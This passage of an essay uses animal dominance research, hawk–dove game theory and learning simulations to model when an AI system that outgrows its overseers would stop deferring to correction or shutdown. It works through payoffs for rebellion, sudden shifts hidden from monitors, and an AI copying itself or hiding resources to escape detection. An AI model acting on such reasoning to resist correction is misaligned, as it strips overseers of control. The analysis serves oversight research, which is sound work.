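A trained agent may keep yielding long after fighting has become the better choice. Suppose the dominant still always plays hawk, but the subordinate now loses only 1 in a clash, compared with 2 when it yields. Fighting is then better by 1, but the agent learns this mainly by fighting, which it rarely does. With about 100 meetings per pair between updates, as in Chicken Coop, an agent that plays hawk 1% of the time would fight about once per update, and one that plays hawk 0.1% of the time would fight about once every ten updates.

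A simple learning rule shows how much this can slow the agent down. In policy-gradient ascent, each step changes the policy in the direction that raises expected reward. Let p be the probability of playing hawk, and let the policy store it as a single number, the log-odds of p. If fighting has an advantage of A, the log-odds rise at a rate of

A × p × (1 − p)

per unit of learning, where a unit of learning is the step size multiplied by the number of steps. When p is close to zero, so is this rate. Solving for the amount of learning needed to go from p to a 50% chance of playing hawk gives

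(1/A) × [(1 − p)/p − p/(1 − p) + 2 ln((1 − p)/p)]

For a starting probability of 1% and an advantage of 1, this is 99 − 0.01 + 9.19, or about 108 units. For a starting probability of 0.1%, it is about 1,013. With a step size of 0.01, those are roughly 10,800 and 101,300 steps. If fighting were better by only 0.1, both step counts would be ten times as large.

The change is also very uneven. The agent's rate of fighting takes 51 of the 108 units to rise from 1% to 2%. It is still only 10% after 95 units, then reaches 50% in the last 13. Somebody monitoring the agent's refusals would see almost no change for most of that period, then a rapid shift. If clashes had become harmful enough to the dominant to give it the 9% threshold, the dominant would start to do better by giving way just as the shift was speeding up.

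These figures come from exact, noiseless updates with a very simple rule, so they do not predict how long a real agent would take. Rachum and colleagues used PPO with a clipping parameter of 0.3, which removes the incentive to raise a move's probability by more than about 30% of its current value in one update. If every update used that full allowance, raising the probability from 1% to 50% would take 15 updates, and raising it from 0.1% to 50% would take 24. The longer delay would then be 1.6 times the shorter one, instead of more than nine times. Inertia can give an overseer more time, but how much depends on details of the training method that have nothing to do with safety.

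### Three agents with the same record

Consider three agents that have yielded equally often, and suppose the cost of a clash falls from 10 to 1 for each of them.

A subordinate with a frozen policy keeps yielding until someone resumes its training. The experienced agents in the transplant experiment may have had frozen policies, since Rachum and colleagues describe training only the newcomers.

Another keeps learning. It yields for a while out of inertia, discovers through its occasional clashes that fighting now costs less, and eventually switches.

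The last agent reasons about payoffs. It compares −1 with −2 and fights at the next meeting, without having tried fighting before. The overseer sees no gradual rise in refusals that could serve as a warning.

Growing stronger also means that such an agent loses less while wearing the dominant down by refusing to yield. In the earlier case, it loses 4 in each clash, only 2 more than it would by yielding, while the dominant loses 50 instead of gaining 5. If the dominant gave way after 20 clashes, the challenger would be ahead after another six rounds, compared with 23 under the original payoffs. It can therefore have reason to rebel even when yielding still gives it a better payoff in a single round.

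A stronger subordinate might still defer if it believed the dominant would never back down. Its deference would then depend on how determined it believed the dominant to be, and a single concession by the dominant could change that belief.

A language model with frozen weights can still reason about the situation described in its prompt, including how much power it has, so freezing an AI system's weights does not necessarily put it in the first group.

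### Conventions that favour the weaker side

People who hope to oversee AI systems stronger than themselves need the stronger side to yield when the weaker side presses its claim. Biologists have studied whether such an arrangement can last. In *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests* (1976), Maynard Smith and Parker looked for evolutionarily stable strategies in fights between rivals of unequal strength. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once nearly everyone follows it, no rare alternative does better.

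In their model the stronger animal wins a fight with probability x. The winner gains a prize worth V, and the loser suffers an injury that costs D. Against an opponent that always fights, the stronger animal can expect xV − (1 − x)D from fighting and 0 from retreating. It therefore does better to retreat when

D/V > x/(1 − x)

Maynard Smith and Parker call a convention "paradoxical" if the stronger side retreats and "common-sense" if the weaker side does. If the stronger side would win 60% of fights, a paradoxical convention requires the harm from an injury to be more than 1.5 times the value of the prize. The harm must be more than 9 times the value if the stronger side would win 90% of fights, and more than 99 times if it would win 99%. *The role of asymmetries in animal contests* (Hammerstein, 1981) took up the same theory. In this theory, as in Chicken, a convention can favour the weaker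 side only while fighting is worse for the stronger side than yielding.

The Chicken Coop payoffs can be read this way too if each clash has a winner, which the original game doesn't have. Suppose the winner gets 5 and two equal agents each win half the time. For a clash to be worth −10 on average, the loser must lose 25. A subordinate that wins with probability x then expects 30x − 25 from a clash, compared with −2 from yielding. Under these assumptions, it would keep yielding to a dominant that always fights until x exceeded about 77%.

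Maynard Smith and Parker doubted that paradoxical conventions occur in nature, largely because they would have trouble getting started. They showed that when rivals value the prize differently, a population that began by ignoring the difference could evolve the common-sense convention but not the paradoxical one. This objection is weaker against learned deference, because two agents can settle their ranks while they are equals. The convention becomes paradoxical later, when the subordinate outgrows the dominant, so it only has to persist between unequal rivals. Maynard Smith and Parker did not test their theory on dominance hierarchies, however, because it left out past experience with the same opponent, which is nearly all that Chicken Coop agents can base their decisions on.

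Parker and Rubenstein's *Role assessment, reserve strategy, and acquisition of information in asymmetric animal conflicts* studies contests in which the side that holds out longer wins and both sides lose more the longer the contest lasts. A convention for settling these contests holds only if the way an animal would behave in a real fight is damaging enough to deter its rival. But animals following a settled convention normally never show how they would fight, so their fighting behaviour can drift over generations. When Parker and Rubenstein allowed for rare mistakes about which animal held which role, only the common-sense convention survived.

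In *The early rise and spread of evolutionary game theory* (Grodwohl and Parker, 2023), Parker writes that his instinct as a naturalist is that animals are unlikely to settle fights by arbitrary cues, but that he cannot fault the proof that they could in a hawk–dove game. Which game better describes correction depends on the agent's options. An agent that must choose between complying and one dangerous act of sabotage is in something like a hawk–dove game, where a convention favouring a weaker overseer can hold. An agent that can delay, argue or partly comply, and stop whenever resistance becomes too harmful to it, is closer to Parker and Rubenstein's contest, where such a convention is more fragile. Similarly, on the overseer's side, a shutdown procedure that nobody has used for years may have stopped working without either party knowing.

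Agents that can observe strength may not rely on a convention. The University of Helsinki's *Asymmetric games (bimatrix games)* describes a strategy called Assessor, which plays hawk when it is stronger than its opponent and dove when it is weaker. *A Game-Theoretical Winner and Loser Model of Dominance Hierarchy Formation* (Kura, Broom and Kandler, 2016) uses a more flexible version, in which each individual fights if the ratio of its strength to its opponent's reaches a threshold. Winning raises an individual's strength, so a subordinate could defeat several rivals and then stop yielding to a dominant it had not fought in the meantime. An agent following either rule would rebel as soon as it judged itself strong enough, even if fighting would still leave it worse off than yielding.

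## Simulated animals that learn how strong they are

An agent that yields until it judges itself strong enough can misjudge its strength. The agents in Chicken Coop could not make this mistake because they were equally strong. But biologists have built simulations in which animals differ in strength and learn how they compare by fighting.

### A round of fighting

The biologist Olof Leimar published one of these simulations in 2021. *Reproductive skew, fighting costs and winner–loser effects in social dominance evolution* (Leimar and Bshary, 2022) keeps its learning rules but groups the rounds into contests and adds lasting injuries. Later work and Leimar's public code use the name SocDom for the model.

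Eight animals spend a season together, and each pair has up to ten contests. The program draws each animal's strength at random from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5. In every round of a contest, an animal observes roughly how its strength compares with its opponent's. About half of the variation in these observations comes from real differences in strength, and the rest from error.

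Each animal then makes an aggressive or a submissive move, much like hawk and dove. The log-odds that it is aggressive are

fG + (1 − f)K + γξ

Here ξ is the current observation, and γ is how heavily the animal weighs it. K is what the animal has learned from meeting this opponent, G is what it has learned from opponents in general, and f, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two. A defeat lowers both K and G, so the loser also becomes more willing to submit to opponents it has never met. Something similar probably happened in Chicken Coop, but in this model f controls the effect directly.

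An aggressive move brings a reward, v. If both animals are aggressive, each also takes a penalty of about e^(−d), where d is how much stronger it is than its opponent. An animal that submits gets neither the reward nor the penalty. If v is 0.9, fighting an equal is worth 0.9 − 1 = −0.1 per round, fighting an opponent weaker by 0.5 is worth 0.29, and fighting one stronger by 0.5 is worth −0.75.

The animal compares the reward it received with the reward it expected, then adjusts both its expectation and its tendency to repeat the move. Computer scientists call this actor-critic learning, because one part (the actor) chooses moves and another (the critic) predicts their reward.

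With these rewards, deference can depend on strength. Unlike in Chicken, an animal that is stronger than its opponent by more than about 0.1 does better by being aggressive even if the opponent fights back. A weaker rival's resistance therefore gives the stronger animal no lasting reason to yield. Only about 12% of randomly drawn pairs are closer in strength than that, and they play something like Chicken, in which either animal could end up dominant.

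### What evolves

This learning takes place within one season. Across generations, natural selection changes nine inherited traits that control the learning, including f, γ, v, the learning rates and the initial tendency to be aggressive. Offspring do not inherit strength. The animals that survive the season breed according to their rank. Leimar and Bshary simulated populations of 32,000 over thousands of generations to find the values at which the traits settled.

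Evolution has shaped the reward signal an animal learns from, and that signal can differ from the number of offspring the animal will have. *The evolutionary consequences of learning under competition* (McNamara, Dall and colleagues, 2024) found that when reinforcement learners compete in games such as hawk–dove, biases in how they value different moves readily evolve.

*Effects of local versus global competition on reproductive skew and sex differences* (Leimar and Bshary, 2022), a follow-up by the same pair, lists the values that evolved under six sets of conditions. The average v ranged from 0.57 to 0.95. The initial log-odds of aggression ranged from 4.1 to 5.5, so a newcomer facing an apparent equal is aggressive 98% to 99.6% of the time and has to learn to submit.

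The simulated animals evolve to defer only because fighting is harmful. When Leimar and Bshary removed both injury and death from the first model, the animals kept fighting, no hierarchies formed, and stronger animals no longer had more offspring than weaker ones.

### Rank, strength and injury

Nearly all pairs settled which animal was dominant in their first contest. The correlation between rank and strength averaged 0.85 to 0.89 in most conditions, so strength accounted for roughly three-quarters of the variation in rank. The correlation was lower, at 0.75 to 0.80, when the top animal took everything that depended on rank. The order of the other seven then mattered less to them and depended less on strength.

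Fighting also weakens the animals. Each round in which both are aggressive adds e^(−d) to an animal's damage, where d is its strength minus its opponent's, and each unit of damage lowers its strength by 0.02. If one animal starts out stronger by 0.5, it loses 0.012 in the first such round and its opponent loses 0.033. If neither gives way, the gap between them doubles after about 16 rounds. Leimar and Bshary warn of a "cost explosion" for weak animals, which may be why these animals limit their fighting.

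The same damage rarely kills. An animal with 100 units of damage would be weaker by 2, or four standard deviations of strength, but would still have a 96% chance of surviving to breed. When Leimar and Bshary made death the only harm from fighting, the animals fought more and many more of them died.

Strength therefore changes in this model, but mostly early in the season, when most of the fighting happens. The weaker animal in a pair loses more strength, which tends to reinforce the order that is forming.

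### Losers that opt out

How much subordinates fight depends on the share of reproduction that dominants take. Leimar and Bshary varied the share of reproduction that depended on rank (20%, 50% or 100%) and how strongly that share favoured the top ranks. Injuries were generally worse when that share was larger and when it favoured the top ranks more strongly.

When all reproduction depended on rank and rose evenly with it, the bottom animals kept competing, fighting more rounds and suffering more damage than the top ones. When only 20% depended on rank and the top animal took all of that share, the bottom animals fought much less. Some submitted to a higher-ranked opponent in their first contest and never fought it. Leimar and Bshary call this the opt-out loser effect. These losers had little to gain by fighting, and they kept an equal share of the other 80% if they survived.

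This fits the earlier calculation, in which an agent has less reason to fight if it keeps more when it yields. So does the follow-up, in which fights became shorter and less damaging when Leimar and Bshary raised the chance that an offspring came from uncontested breeding, from 10% to 50%.

The follow-up also let dominants interfere with their subordinates' breeding, though this also did the dominants some harm. Strong interference evolved when animals competed for offspring only within their own group. In those conditions f rose from about 0.08 to 0.25, so one defeat did more to discourage an animal from fighting others. However, Leimar found in 2021 that when such loser effects are very strong, hierarchies in larger groups form slowly or not at all.

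To see what the animals had learned, Leimar and Bshary let the survivors of a season recover from their injuries but keep their learning. They then paired each survivor with a new, inexperienced opponent of exactly the same strength. Without the earlier learning, each would have won half the time. Former top animals won more than half the time, and former subordinates won less than half. The subordinates' win rate dropped most where most reproduction had not depended on rank.

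The subordinates had regained their full strength and faced an equally strong opponent. Their reluctance to fight came from earlier encounters with stronger opponents and from old injuries that no longer affected them.

### DomWorld

The agents in DomWorld, a model by the biologist Charlotte Hemelrijk, form hierarchies without maximising any reward. They move through a virtual space, return to the group if they stray too far, and may fight when another agent comes too close. An agent with fighting power a beats one with fighting power b with probability a/(a + b), and the winner's power then rises by as much as the loser's falls.

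A fight changes the animals' power more when its result is less expected. *Hierarchical development of dominance through the winner-loser effect and socio-spatial structure* (van Haeringen and Hemelrijk, 2022) compares one version of the model with hens. In that version, the number of points that move from the loser to the winner is 9 times the chance that the winner would have lost. In an invented example, A has a power of 30 and B has 10, so A has a 75% chance of winning. If A wins, it takes 2.25 points from B, and its chance of winning their next fight rises to 81%. If B wins, it takes 6.75 points from A, and A's chance falls to 58%.

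Van Haeringen and Hemelrijk ran 14 groups of four agents through 518 interactions each. About 98% of the complete hierarchies had no cycles. This matched the hens, but the researchers had tuned the intensity of aggression to make it match. Ranks changed in only 1.7% of interactions, and more than half of those changes came in the first 60 interactions.

Fighting power in DomWorld keeps changing after ranks have formed, but only through wins and losses, so these changes usually strengthen the existing order. Van Haeringen and Hemelrijk froze each agent's power at its value at the end of an earlier run. Reversals, in which the loser of a pair's last fight wins the next one, then rose from 3.9% to 8.5% of interactions.

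A starting advantage can still shrink. In *Female emancipation in a male dominant, sexually dimorphic primate under natural conditions*, simulated males begin with more power than females and fight more intensely. A review of DomWorld studies, *The Self-organization of Social Complexity in Group-Living Animals*, reports that females become more similar to males in rank as aggression in the group becomes fiercer.

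A DomWorld agent's view of its own strength cannot be out of date, because one number is both its fighting power and its record of success. The agent is also unlikely to stop testing its strength altogether. In one variant, an agent first simulates the fight, using the same odds as the real one, and attacks only if it wins the simulation. A subordinate with a 25% chance of winning would still attack at a quarter of its opportunities, and would win a real fight at about 6% of all opportunities.

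### Updating a belief

Perkes and Laskowski (2025), in *Bayesian updating for self-assessment explains social dominance and winner–loser effects*, kept belief and strength apart. Each of their simulated animals has a fixed size, on a scale from 1 to 100, which stands for its strength. It can judge an opponent's size with a typical error of about 3 points, but its first guess at its own size has a typical error of 20. The more likely it thinks it is to win, the more effort it makes. Its score in a contest is

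0.7 × size/100 + 0.3 × effort

and the animal with the lower score wins with probability ½ × (lower score/higher score)^6.3.

After a contest, each animal updates its belief about its own size using Bayes' theorem, which gives more weight to the sizes that would have made the result likely. Small animals rarely beat large ones, so an animal that has just beaten a large one raises its estimate of its own size. It then tries harder and wins more often, although its size has not changed. Losing has the opposite effect.

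Suppose two animals of size 50 meet, and early defeats have left one with an effort of 0.2 while the other's is 0.5. Their scores are 0.41 and 0.50, so the discouraged animal wins 14% of the time instead of half.

An animal that loses early through bad luck can recover, because it can still win with low effort. Even with no effort, it would win about 5% of these contests, and such a surprising win would greatly raise its estimate of its own strength. Perkes and Laskowski found that unlucky animals tended to recover from early losses. They contrast this with an earlier Bayesian model by Fawcett and Johnstone, in which animals are either strong or weak and play either hawk or dove. In that model, losers often kept playing dove and learned nothing more about their strength.

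An animal's mistaken estimate of its own size can last a long time. Perkes and Laskowski made some simulated animals win their first contest, and these animals still overestimated their size on average after 100 more contests. In simulated experiments of moderate size, the animals' later wins and losses generally did not reveal the error. An observer who sees only which animal yields could therefore miss a false self-estimate.

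Unlike the agents in Chicken Coop, animals of identical size did not form stable linear hierarchies in this model, because each correctly concluded that it could win. They did form ranks when Perkes and Laskowski made winners grow after each win.

### When a subordinate outgrows its estimate

None of these models strengthens a settled subordinate by some means other than fighting and then has it face the animal that used to beat it. In SocDom, fighting only weakens animals, recovery only restores their earlier strength, and the recovered animals meet strangers. In DomWorld and in Perkes and Laskowski's extension, a subordinate can gain strength only by winning.

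The published equations give a rough idea of what would happen if a subordinate became stronger. A SocDom subordinate whose log-odds of aggression toward its dominant had fallen to −5 (an invented figure) would be aggressive in 0.7% of rounds. If its strength then rose by 1, or two standard deviations, its observations would shift by about 0.7 in its favour. With the values of γ that evolved in the follow-up (0.6 to 2.5), it would still be aggressive in only 1% to 4% of rounds. The animal can see that it is stronger, but what it learned while weaker outweighs this. It would have to fight, and find fighting rewarding, before its behaviour changed much.

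A subordinate in Perkes and Laskowski's model would discover sooner that it had grown. If it grew from 50 to 70 without noticing and made no effort, it would still win 44% of its contests against an animal of size 50 that made an effort of 0.5. Those wins would raise its estimate of its own size. It would learn more slowly if it had a long history of contests, because it assumes that its size never changes and so counts old defeats as evidence about its present size. Perkes and Laskowski found that a single win changed an animal's later results less when the animal had already been through more contests.

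It is unclear which kind of learning is closer to how real animals learn. Leimar and McNamara doubt that animals do full Bayesian updating in complicated social settings, and expect them to use simpler rules. Perkes and Laskowski reply in effect that any good reinforcement learner should come close to the Bayesian answer. But neither kind of learner can correct an estimate without evidence. Perkes and Laskowski's simulated animals get a result from every meeting, while a SocDom animal that submits learns little about how a fight would have gone.

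A loser that no longer tests itself may therefore keep deferring to an opponent it could now beat. An AI system that has outgrown its controls might likewise defer to its overseer, but only because it underestimated its own strength. One accidental success, perhaps during further training, could correct that mistake. An overseer who relied on the mistake would have to keep the agent from finding out what it could do, which would be harder with a more capable agent.

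## Real animals whose relative power changes

Neuroscientists have given subordinate mice something close to that accidental success. In *History of winning remodels thalamo-PFC circuit to reinforce social dominance*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2017) used the tube test, which stages the kind of head-on encounter that Reinwald and colleagues watched in their enclosure's tubes. They found that the firing of some neurons in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, near the front of the brain, tracked how much effort a mouse was making from moment to moment. When they stimulated this region in subordinate mice, the mice started winning at once.

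In optogenetics, a virus carries the gene for a light-sensitive protein into the neurons, and an implanted optical fibre then activates them with light. The light makes a mouse push more, but its body stays the same. Mice that had been losing won when stimulated, so they had probably been yielding to some opponents they could have pushed back.

*Dynamic influences on the neural encoding of social valence* (2022), a review, reports that stimulating the region with light often also raises a male mouse's rank after the light is off. Winning also strengthens a connection from the thalamus, deeper in the brain, to the region, and the stronger connection reinforces dominant behaviour. Stimulating this connection was enough to make mice win and rise in rank.

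The evidence that brain stimulation makes mice push more is firmer than the evidence that it raises their rank. *Regulation of social interaction in mice by a frontostriatal circuit* (2023) reports that after repeated stimulation, low-ranking mice pushed significantly more but showed only a trend toward higher rank. *Glutamatergic projections from the substantia nigra pars reticulata* (2026) reports a clearer rise in rank from stimulating a different part of the brain with pulses of blue light just before the mice entered the tube. Control mice received a virus without the light-sensitive protein, and their ranks did not change, so the light alone cannot explain the rise.

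The stimulated mice stopped deferring without growing larger or more muscular, though these results don't show whether they felt more confident, less afraid or simply more energetic. By analogy, further training could end an AI system's deference without making the system more capable, and an overseer who watched only for new capabilities would miss the change.

### When the dominant disappears

In the African cichlid fish *Astatotilapia burtoni*, dominant males hold territories and court females, while subordinate males have no territory, lack the dominant males' colouring and are less fertile. Burmeister, Jarvis and Fernald (2005), in *Rapid Behavioral and Genomic Responses to Social Opportunity*, tested how quickly a subordinate male changes once the male above him is gone.

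The researchers turned seven of ten dominant males into subordinates. These seven spent 12 days in a tank with several larger dominant males, then two days in another tank with four females and one larger male that already held the territory. On the fifteenth morning, an hour before the lights came on, the researchers wore night-vision goggles and took the larger male away from four of the seven. The subordinates could not see that he was gone until the lights came on. For the other three, the researchers dipped a net into the water but left the larger male in place.

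All four males that had lost their dominant male took on dominant colours and behaviour within minutes. Within 14 minutes of the lights coming on, they were behaving dominantly at least as often as males that had been dominant throughout. They also made more threats than the males that had been dominant throughout, directing them at dominant males they could see in neighbouring tanks. The three males whose dominant male had stayed kept fleeing from him.

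Two weeks of steady yielding therefore left no habit strong enough to delay the change by even an hour. The fish's behavior also changed before their bodies did. The suppressed males' testes averaged 0.46% of body mass, compared with 0.78% in the stable dominants, although the difference could be due to chance because there were so few fish. Testes take about a week to grow after a male becomes dominant.

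These subordinates may have changed so quickly partly because they had all been dominant two weeks earlier. In older experiments, researchers moved males that had been subordinate for longer into a new community where they were the largest. Those males took up to a day to start behaving dominantly and at least a week to match established dominants. Burmeister and colleagues attribute much of the delay to the move, since a fish that has just been netted first tries to escape. They also suspect that recent experience of dominance helped their own males.

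The larger male's absence was about as large a shift in relative power as there can be, because he could no longer fight. The experiment does not show whether the smaller males would have yielded again if he had come back, because the researchers killed them 20 minutes after their first dominant behaviour to examine their brains. It also does not show what they would have done if he had stayed but weakened. In this species, though, fast-growing subordinates often try to take territories from faltering dominants. In constant laboratory conditions, relationships between males last 7 to 9.5 weeks on average. When researchers varied the surroundings to mimic nature, males remained subordinate for only about four weeks at a time and dominant for about three.

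An overseer whose monitoring failed for an hour would be much like the missing male. If an agent's deference worked like the cichlids', the agent would not need a long period of learning before it took advantage of the failure.

### Opponents that remember each other

Deference lasts longer in some other animals. In *How feedback and feed-forward mechanisms link determinants of social dominance*, Dehnen, Arbon and colleagues review what decides contests across many species and group the causes under five headings: the contestants' attributes, such as size; how much each values the prize; winner and loser effects; the pair's history; and support from third parties. They think several of these act together in most species.

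Of the five, a pair's history is the most likely to keep a subordinate yielding after it has grown. Barnacle goslings that know each other usually keep their old dominance relationship even after their sizes change, unless the difference in size or weight becomes very large. When two goslings do not know each other, the bigger and heavier one dominates.

This is the closest animal parallel to correctable AI, because the same two individuals stay together while their relative power shifts. The result looks like the calculation for the game of Chicken, in which a subordinate can grow considerably stronger before fighting becomes the better choice. But the smaller gosling's authority could also last because its opponent has not noticed the change or has rarely tested it. We cannot tell from the goslings' behaviour alone whether the larger one defers because the convention still benefits it or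 because its estimate of their relative strength is out of date.

Experiments on other animals help show what the subordinate remembers. American lobsters that have lost a fight avoid fighting the same opponent again but readily fight an unfamiliar lobster that has won a fight with another lobster. A general loss of confidence would have made them avoid both. When researchers altered the head markings that signal status in golden-crowned sparrows, the change influenced which bird dominated between strangers but not between flockmates, who already knew their relative rank.

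Deference of this kind would protect an overseer who looked weaker than before. It would not transfer easily to a replacement, who would have no history of winning against the agent. The goslings suggest that relative strength matters most between strangers. An organisation that changed its staff or its monitoring system after an agent had become powerful might therefore lose deference that the agent would have kept showing to the people it had trained with.

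Animals can also stop yielding because they need the prize more, without having grown stronger. Hungry male fruit flies fight harder over food than well-fed ones, and male house crickets fight harder over a female if they have had no previous access to any. Among blue-black grassquits, a small bird, those in poor condition are more aggressive over food, and more often dominant, than those in good condition. Leimar and McNamara describe a similar result from speckled wood butterflies in a large outdoor cage, where a male that had recently met females near a territory persisted longer in contests over that territory.

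These cases support the earlier calculation that deference on small matters is weak evidence of deference on large ones. They also suggest that yielding repeatedly can make an animal less likely to yield later. An animal that keeps losing contests over food gets hungrier, values the next meal more and has more reason to fight for it. Dehnen and colleagues note that researchers have rarely demonstrated this whole loop, because most studies cover only the step from hunger to winning.

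### Subordinates that stay small

Rank often affects strength as well as depending on it. Dominant rainbow trout occupy the best feeding positions and grow faster than their subordinates. Larger Japanese rice fish chase smaller ones away from scarce food and outgrow them. In such species the dominant animal's early advantage tends to grow, so a subordinate may seldom become strong enough to challenge it.

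Some subordinate fish limit their own growth so that they stay smaller than the fish ranked above them and avoid conflict (Buston 2003; Wong and others 2008, both cited by Dehnen and colleagues). Their deference includes giving up the strength that would let them win a contest, as well as yielding in one.

An overseer would find this kind of deference very attractive, since an agent that refrained from acquiring servers, money or influence would remain easy to correct. But the usual explanation for the fish's restraint is that a subordinate that grows too close to the dominant's size risks a fight and eviction from the group.

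Such restraint depends on the subordinate's chance of winning a fight and on how much each rank is worth to it. As an invented example, suppose the subordinate's place in the group is worth 10 to it, the dominant's place is worth 30, and eviction is worth nothing. If the subordinate grows large enough to provoke a fight and has a 20% chance of winning, it can expect 6, so it does better to stay small. If it has a 40% chance, it can expect 12, so it does better to grow. With these values, growing becomes the better choice once its chance of winning exceeds one in three.

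A fish has to grow gradually, so it passes through sizes at which the dominant can see the threat and still defeat it. An AI system could skip that stage if it could copy itself onto many machines at once, or hide its resources until it had enough. The overseer would then need to detect the attempt before it succeeded, whereas the dominant fish only has to notice that its neighbour is getting bigger.

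Meerkats grow in response to rivals, whereas some fish stay small. When researchers made a subordinate meerkat grow faster, others of the same sex in its group ate more and grew faster too. A meerkat that becomes the dominant breeder also has a growth spurt, and the size of the spurt depends on how much larger it is than the next-largest subordinate of its sex. AI agents serving competing companies might likewise have a reason to gain resources because the others were gaining them, even if each agent deferred to its own overseer.

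### Hyenas and their supporters

Spotted hyenas often yield to lighter animals. In *Social support drives female dominance in the spotted hyaena*, Vullioud, Davidian and colleagues (2018) asked whether females dominate males because of their bodies or because of their supporters. Their data covered 4,133 hostile interactions over 21 years among 748 hyenas from eight clans in Tanzania's Ngorongoro Crater. According to CNRS News, they identified a hyena as the winner if it lunged, chased, bit or pushed, and as the loser if it retreated or cowered with its ears down and its tail between its legs.

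For every such pair, the researchers used an algorithm to predict which of the two each clan member would support. They based the algorithm on observed cases of support and a family tree of the population. For example, if nine clan members would probably back a light female and four a heavy male, the female had the greater potential support.

The hyena with more potential support dominated in every kind of encounter the researchers examined. *The power of social support*, an account by Leibniz-IZW, the institute that runs the long-term project, reports that the difference in support correctly predicted the dominant hyena in almost all encounters. The effects of sex and body mass appeared negligible once the statistical analysis accounted for support. Supporters did not have to join in or even approach. Vullioud attributes the result to how confident a hyena is of getting help if it needs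 it.

This was an observational study, so something correlated with support might have caused the pattern. For instance, hyenas inherit their ranks, and if high-ranking families also have more living members, a convention about rank could make support look more important than it is. But the pattern also held between hyenas from different clans, which have no shared order of inherited ranks, so inherited rank is unlikely to explain the whole result.

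When a male moves to another clan, his power changes because he loses the relatives who would have backed him, even though his body is the same. Female dominance is nearly absolute in clans with many immigrant males, while males win almost as often as females do in clans with many males born there. This comparison is mostly between different males, and those that leave may differ from those that stay, but body mass has a negligible effect, so physical weakness can't easily explain the gap.

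Relative power includes allies, so a heavy hyena that yields to a light one with nine supporters is deferring to a stronger party, though it may look like the reverse. Hyenas, like stags, appear to defer because they expect to lose, but hyenas expect to lose to a group.

### How the order is overturned

If social support maintains a hyena's rank, a change in support should be able to change that rank. Strauss and Holekamp studied this over 27 years in five generations of wild hyenas in Kenya (*Social alliances improve rank and fitness in convention-based societies*, 2019). A young female normally ranks just below her mother and above her older siblings, whatever her size. Scientific American reports that the researchers saw smaller hyenas come to dominate larger ones, and severely wounded hyenas come to dominate healthy ones.

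PBS's *For Hyenas, Climbing the Social Ladder is Easier with Friends* describes data on over 12,500 aggressive interactions among 249 adult females. Lower-ranking females raised their rank in only a small fraction of these interactions. Those who repeatedly formed coalitions with their closest allies were more likely to rise. One female, Waffles, went from the lowest rank in her clan to the highest within a year, though she was neither the biggest nor the strongest.

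Many of these revolts involved little violence. Two females would walk shoulder to shoulder toward a higher-ranking one with their tails bristling, and she could stand her ground or crouch and tuck in her tail. Sometimes she stood her ground and the encounter ended in injury. Most coalitions, though, reinforced the existing order.

Before the study, Strauss gave two possible explanations for why low-ranking hyenas so rarely rebel. One is that their superiors have too many allies, which predicts that revolts will follow when a high-ranking hyena loses some of them. The other is that challenging is harmful in itself, through punishment or the strain of living in an unstable group, which predicts that challengers will have more wounds and higher levels of stress hormones. The published result supports a role for alliances but does not rule out the second explanation. The two are compatible,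 because allies can make a challenge harmful.

Coalitions may also partly result from a rise in rank, since a rising female could be a more attractive ally, and the observational data cannot fully rule this out. But the gains in rank mattered a great deal. *Social Inequality and Its Dynamics in Spotted Hyenas* (Strauss, 2019) describes how rank changes contribute to dynasties, with small differences in rank growing over several generations.

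A dominance order that rests on support from others can be arbitrary and still be very hard for any one member to change. Suppose ten equally strong onlookers each back whichever side they expect the others to back. If they all expect support for A, then A dominates B, and no onlooker gains by switching alone. If they all came to expect support for B, B would dominate just as securely. This convention among the onlookers gives A real power over B, but A can lose that power quickly if their expectations change, even if A and B stay the same.

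### When relatives are taken away

Japanese macaques allow a more direct test, because researchers can remove an animal's supporters and see whether its rank changes. Females inherit their rank from their mothers, so relatives hold neighbouring ranks. In experiments published in 1988, Bernard Chapais found that inherited ranks could reverse when females were separated from their kin.

By contrast, when Chapais and Larose reversed ranks between peers in an experiment from the same year (*Experimental rank reversals among peers in Macaca fuscata*, 1988), the new ranks lasted after kin support ended. So kin support was sometimes needed only to establish deference.

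The two results may differ because the remaining opponents differed in relative strength. Two peers without relatives are roughly equal, much like a pair in Chicken Coop, and an established convention between them can survive. A lone female facing an intact family is far weaker than her opponents, who have little to fear from challenging her. If this explanation is right, an overseer that lost its supporters would not automatically lose its authority. Whether it did would depend on how strong the agent was by then and whether the agent had supporters of its own.

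Young Bewick's swans are much less likely to win contests when their parents are absent. In wild crested macaques, males reached higher ranks after taking part in coalitions than after being targeted by them, according to *Temporal dynamics and fitness consequences of coalition formation in male primates* (2022). However, only about 30% of these coalitions included a partner that ranked below the target.

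Female bonobos often dominate males, although males are larger. *Drivers of female power in bonobos* (2025) reports that 85% of female coalitions targeted males, and that males submitted more often where females formed more coalitions. The link between coalitions and submission was statistically significant in one of the paper's two models and only a trend in the other. *Dynamics of Intersexual Dominance and Adult Sex-Ratio in Wild Vervet Monkeys* (2020) found that female vervet monkeys in conflict with a male more often had another female's support when males made up a larger share of the group, although the data came from only four groups.

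*Female Dominance over Males in Primates* (2008) argues that coalitions are infrequent compared with one-on-one fights, so they probably don't explain by themselves the link between female dominance and the share of males in a group. Winner and loser effects could be responsible instead. Dominance could also lead to coalitions, if females who already dominate males find it easier to join coalitions against them.

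The objection about cause and effect is a serious one for the bonobo and vervet results. The objection about frequency is weaker, because support can deter a challenge without anybody providing it. The Chicken Coop payoffs show how. Take a subordinate that has grown strong enough to lose only 1 in a clash with the dominant alone, compared with 2 when it yields. Suppose that if the dominant's allies join in, the subordinate loses 10. If the dominant always presses its claim and its allies join in with probability r, then a clash costs the subordinate on average

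(1 − r) × 1 + r × 10 = 1 + 9r

Yielding is better when this exceeds 2, which happens when r is above 1/9, or about 11%. Allies who would help in only one clash in eight could keep such a subordinate yielding, and nobody would see them help as long as it yielded.

### What allies could do for an overseer

A person overseeing a powerful AI system might be like the light hyena, unable to win alone but backed by others who could. These backers might include data centre staff, the electricity supplier, the courts, the police and other AI systems. The overseer could remain dominant over an individually far more capable system as long as the backers would support the overseer and the system had learned that they would.

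By the same calculation, the allies must join in more often when the agent has more to lose. If yielding means being shut down, and the agent loses 9 instead of 2, it does better to yield only if 1 + 9r is greater than 9, so the allies must join in at least 89% of the time. Doubtful or slow support might therefore be enough for small corrections but not for shutdown, the correction that matters most.

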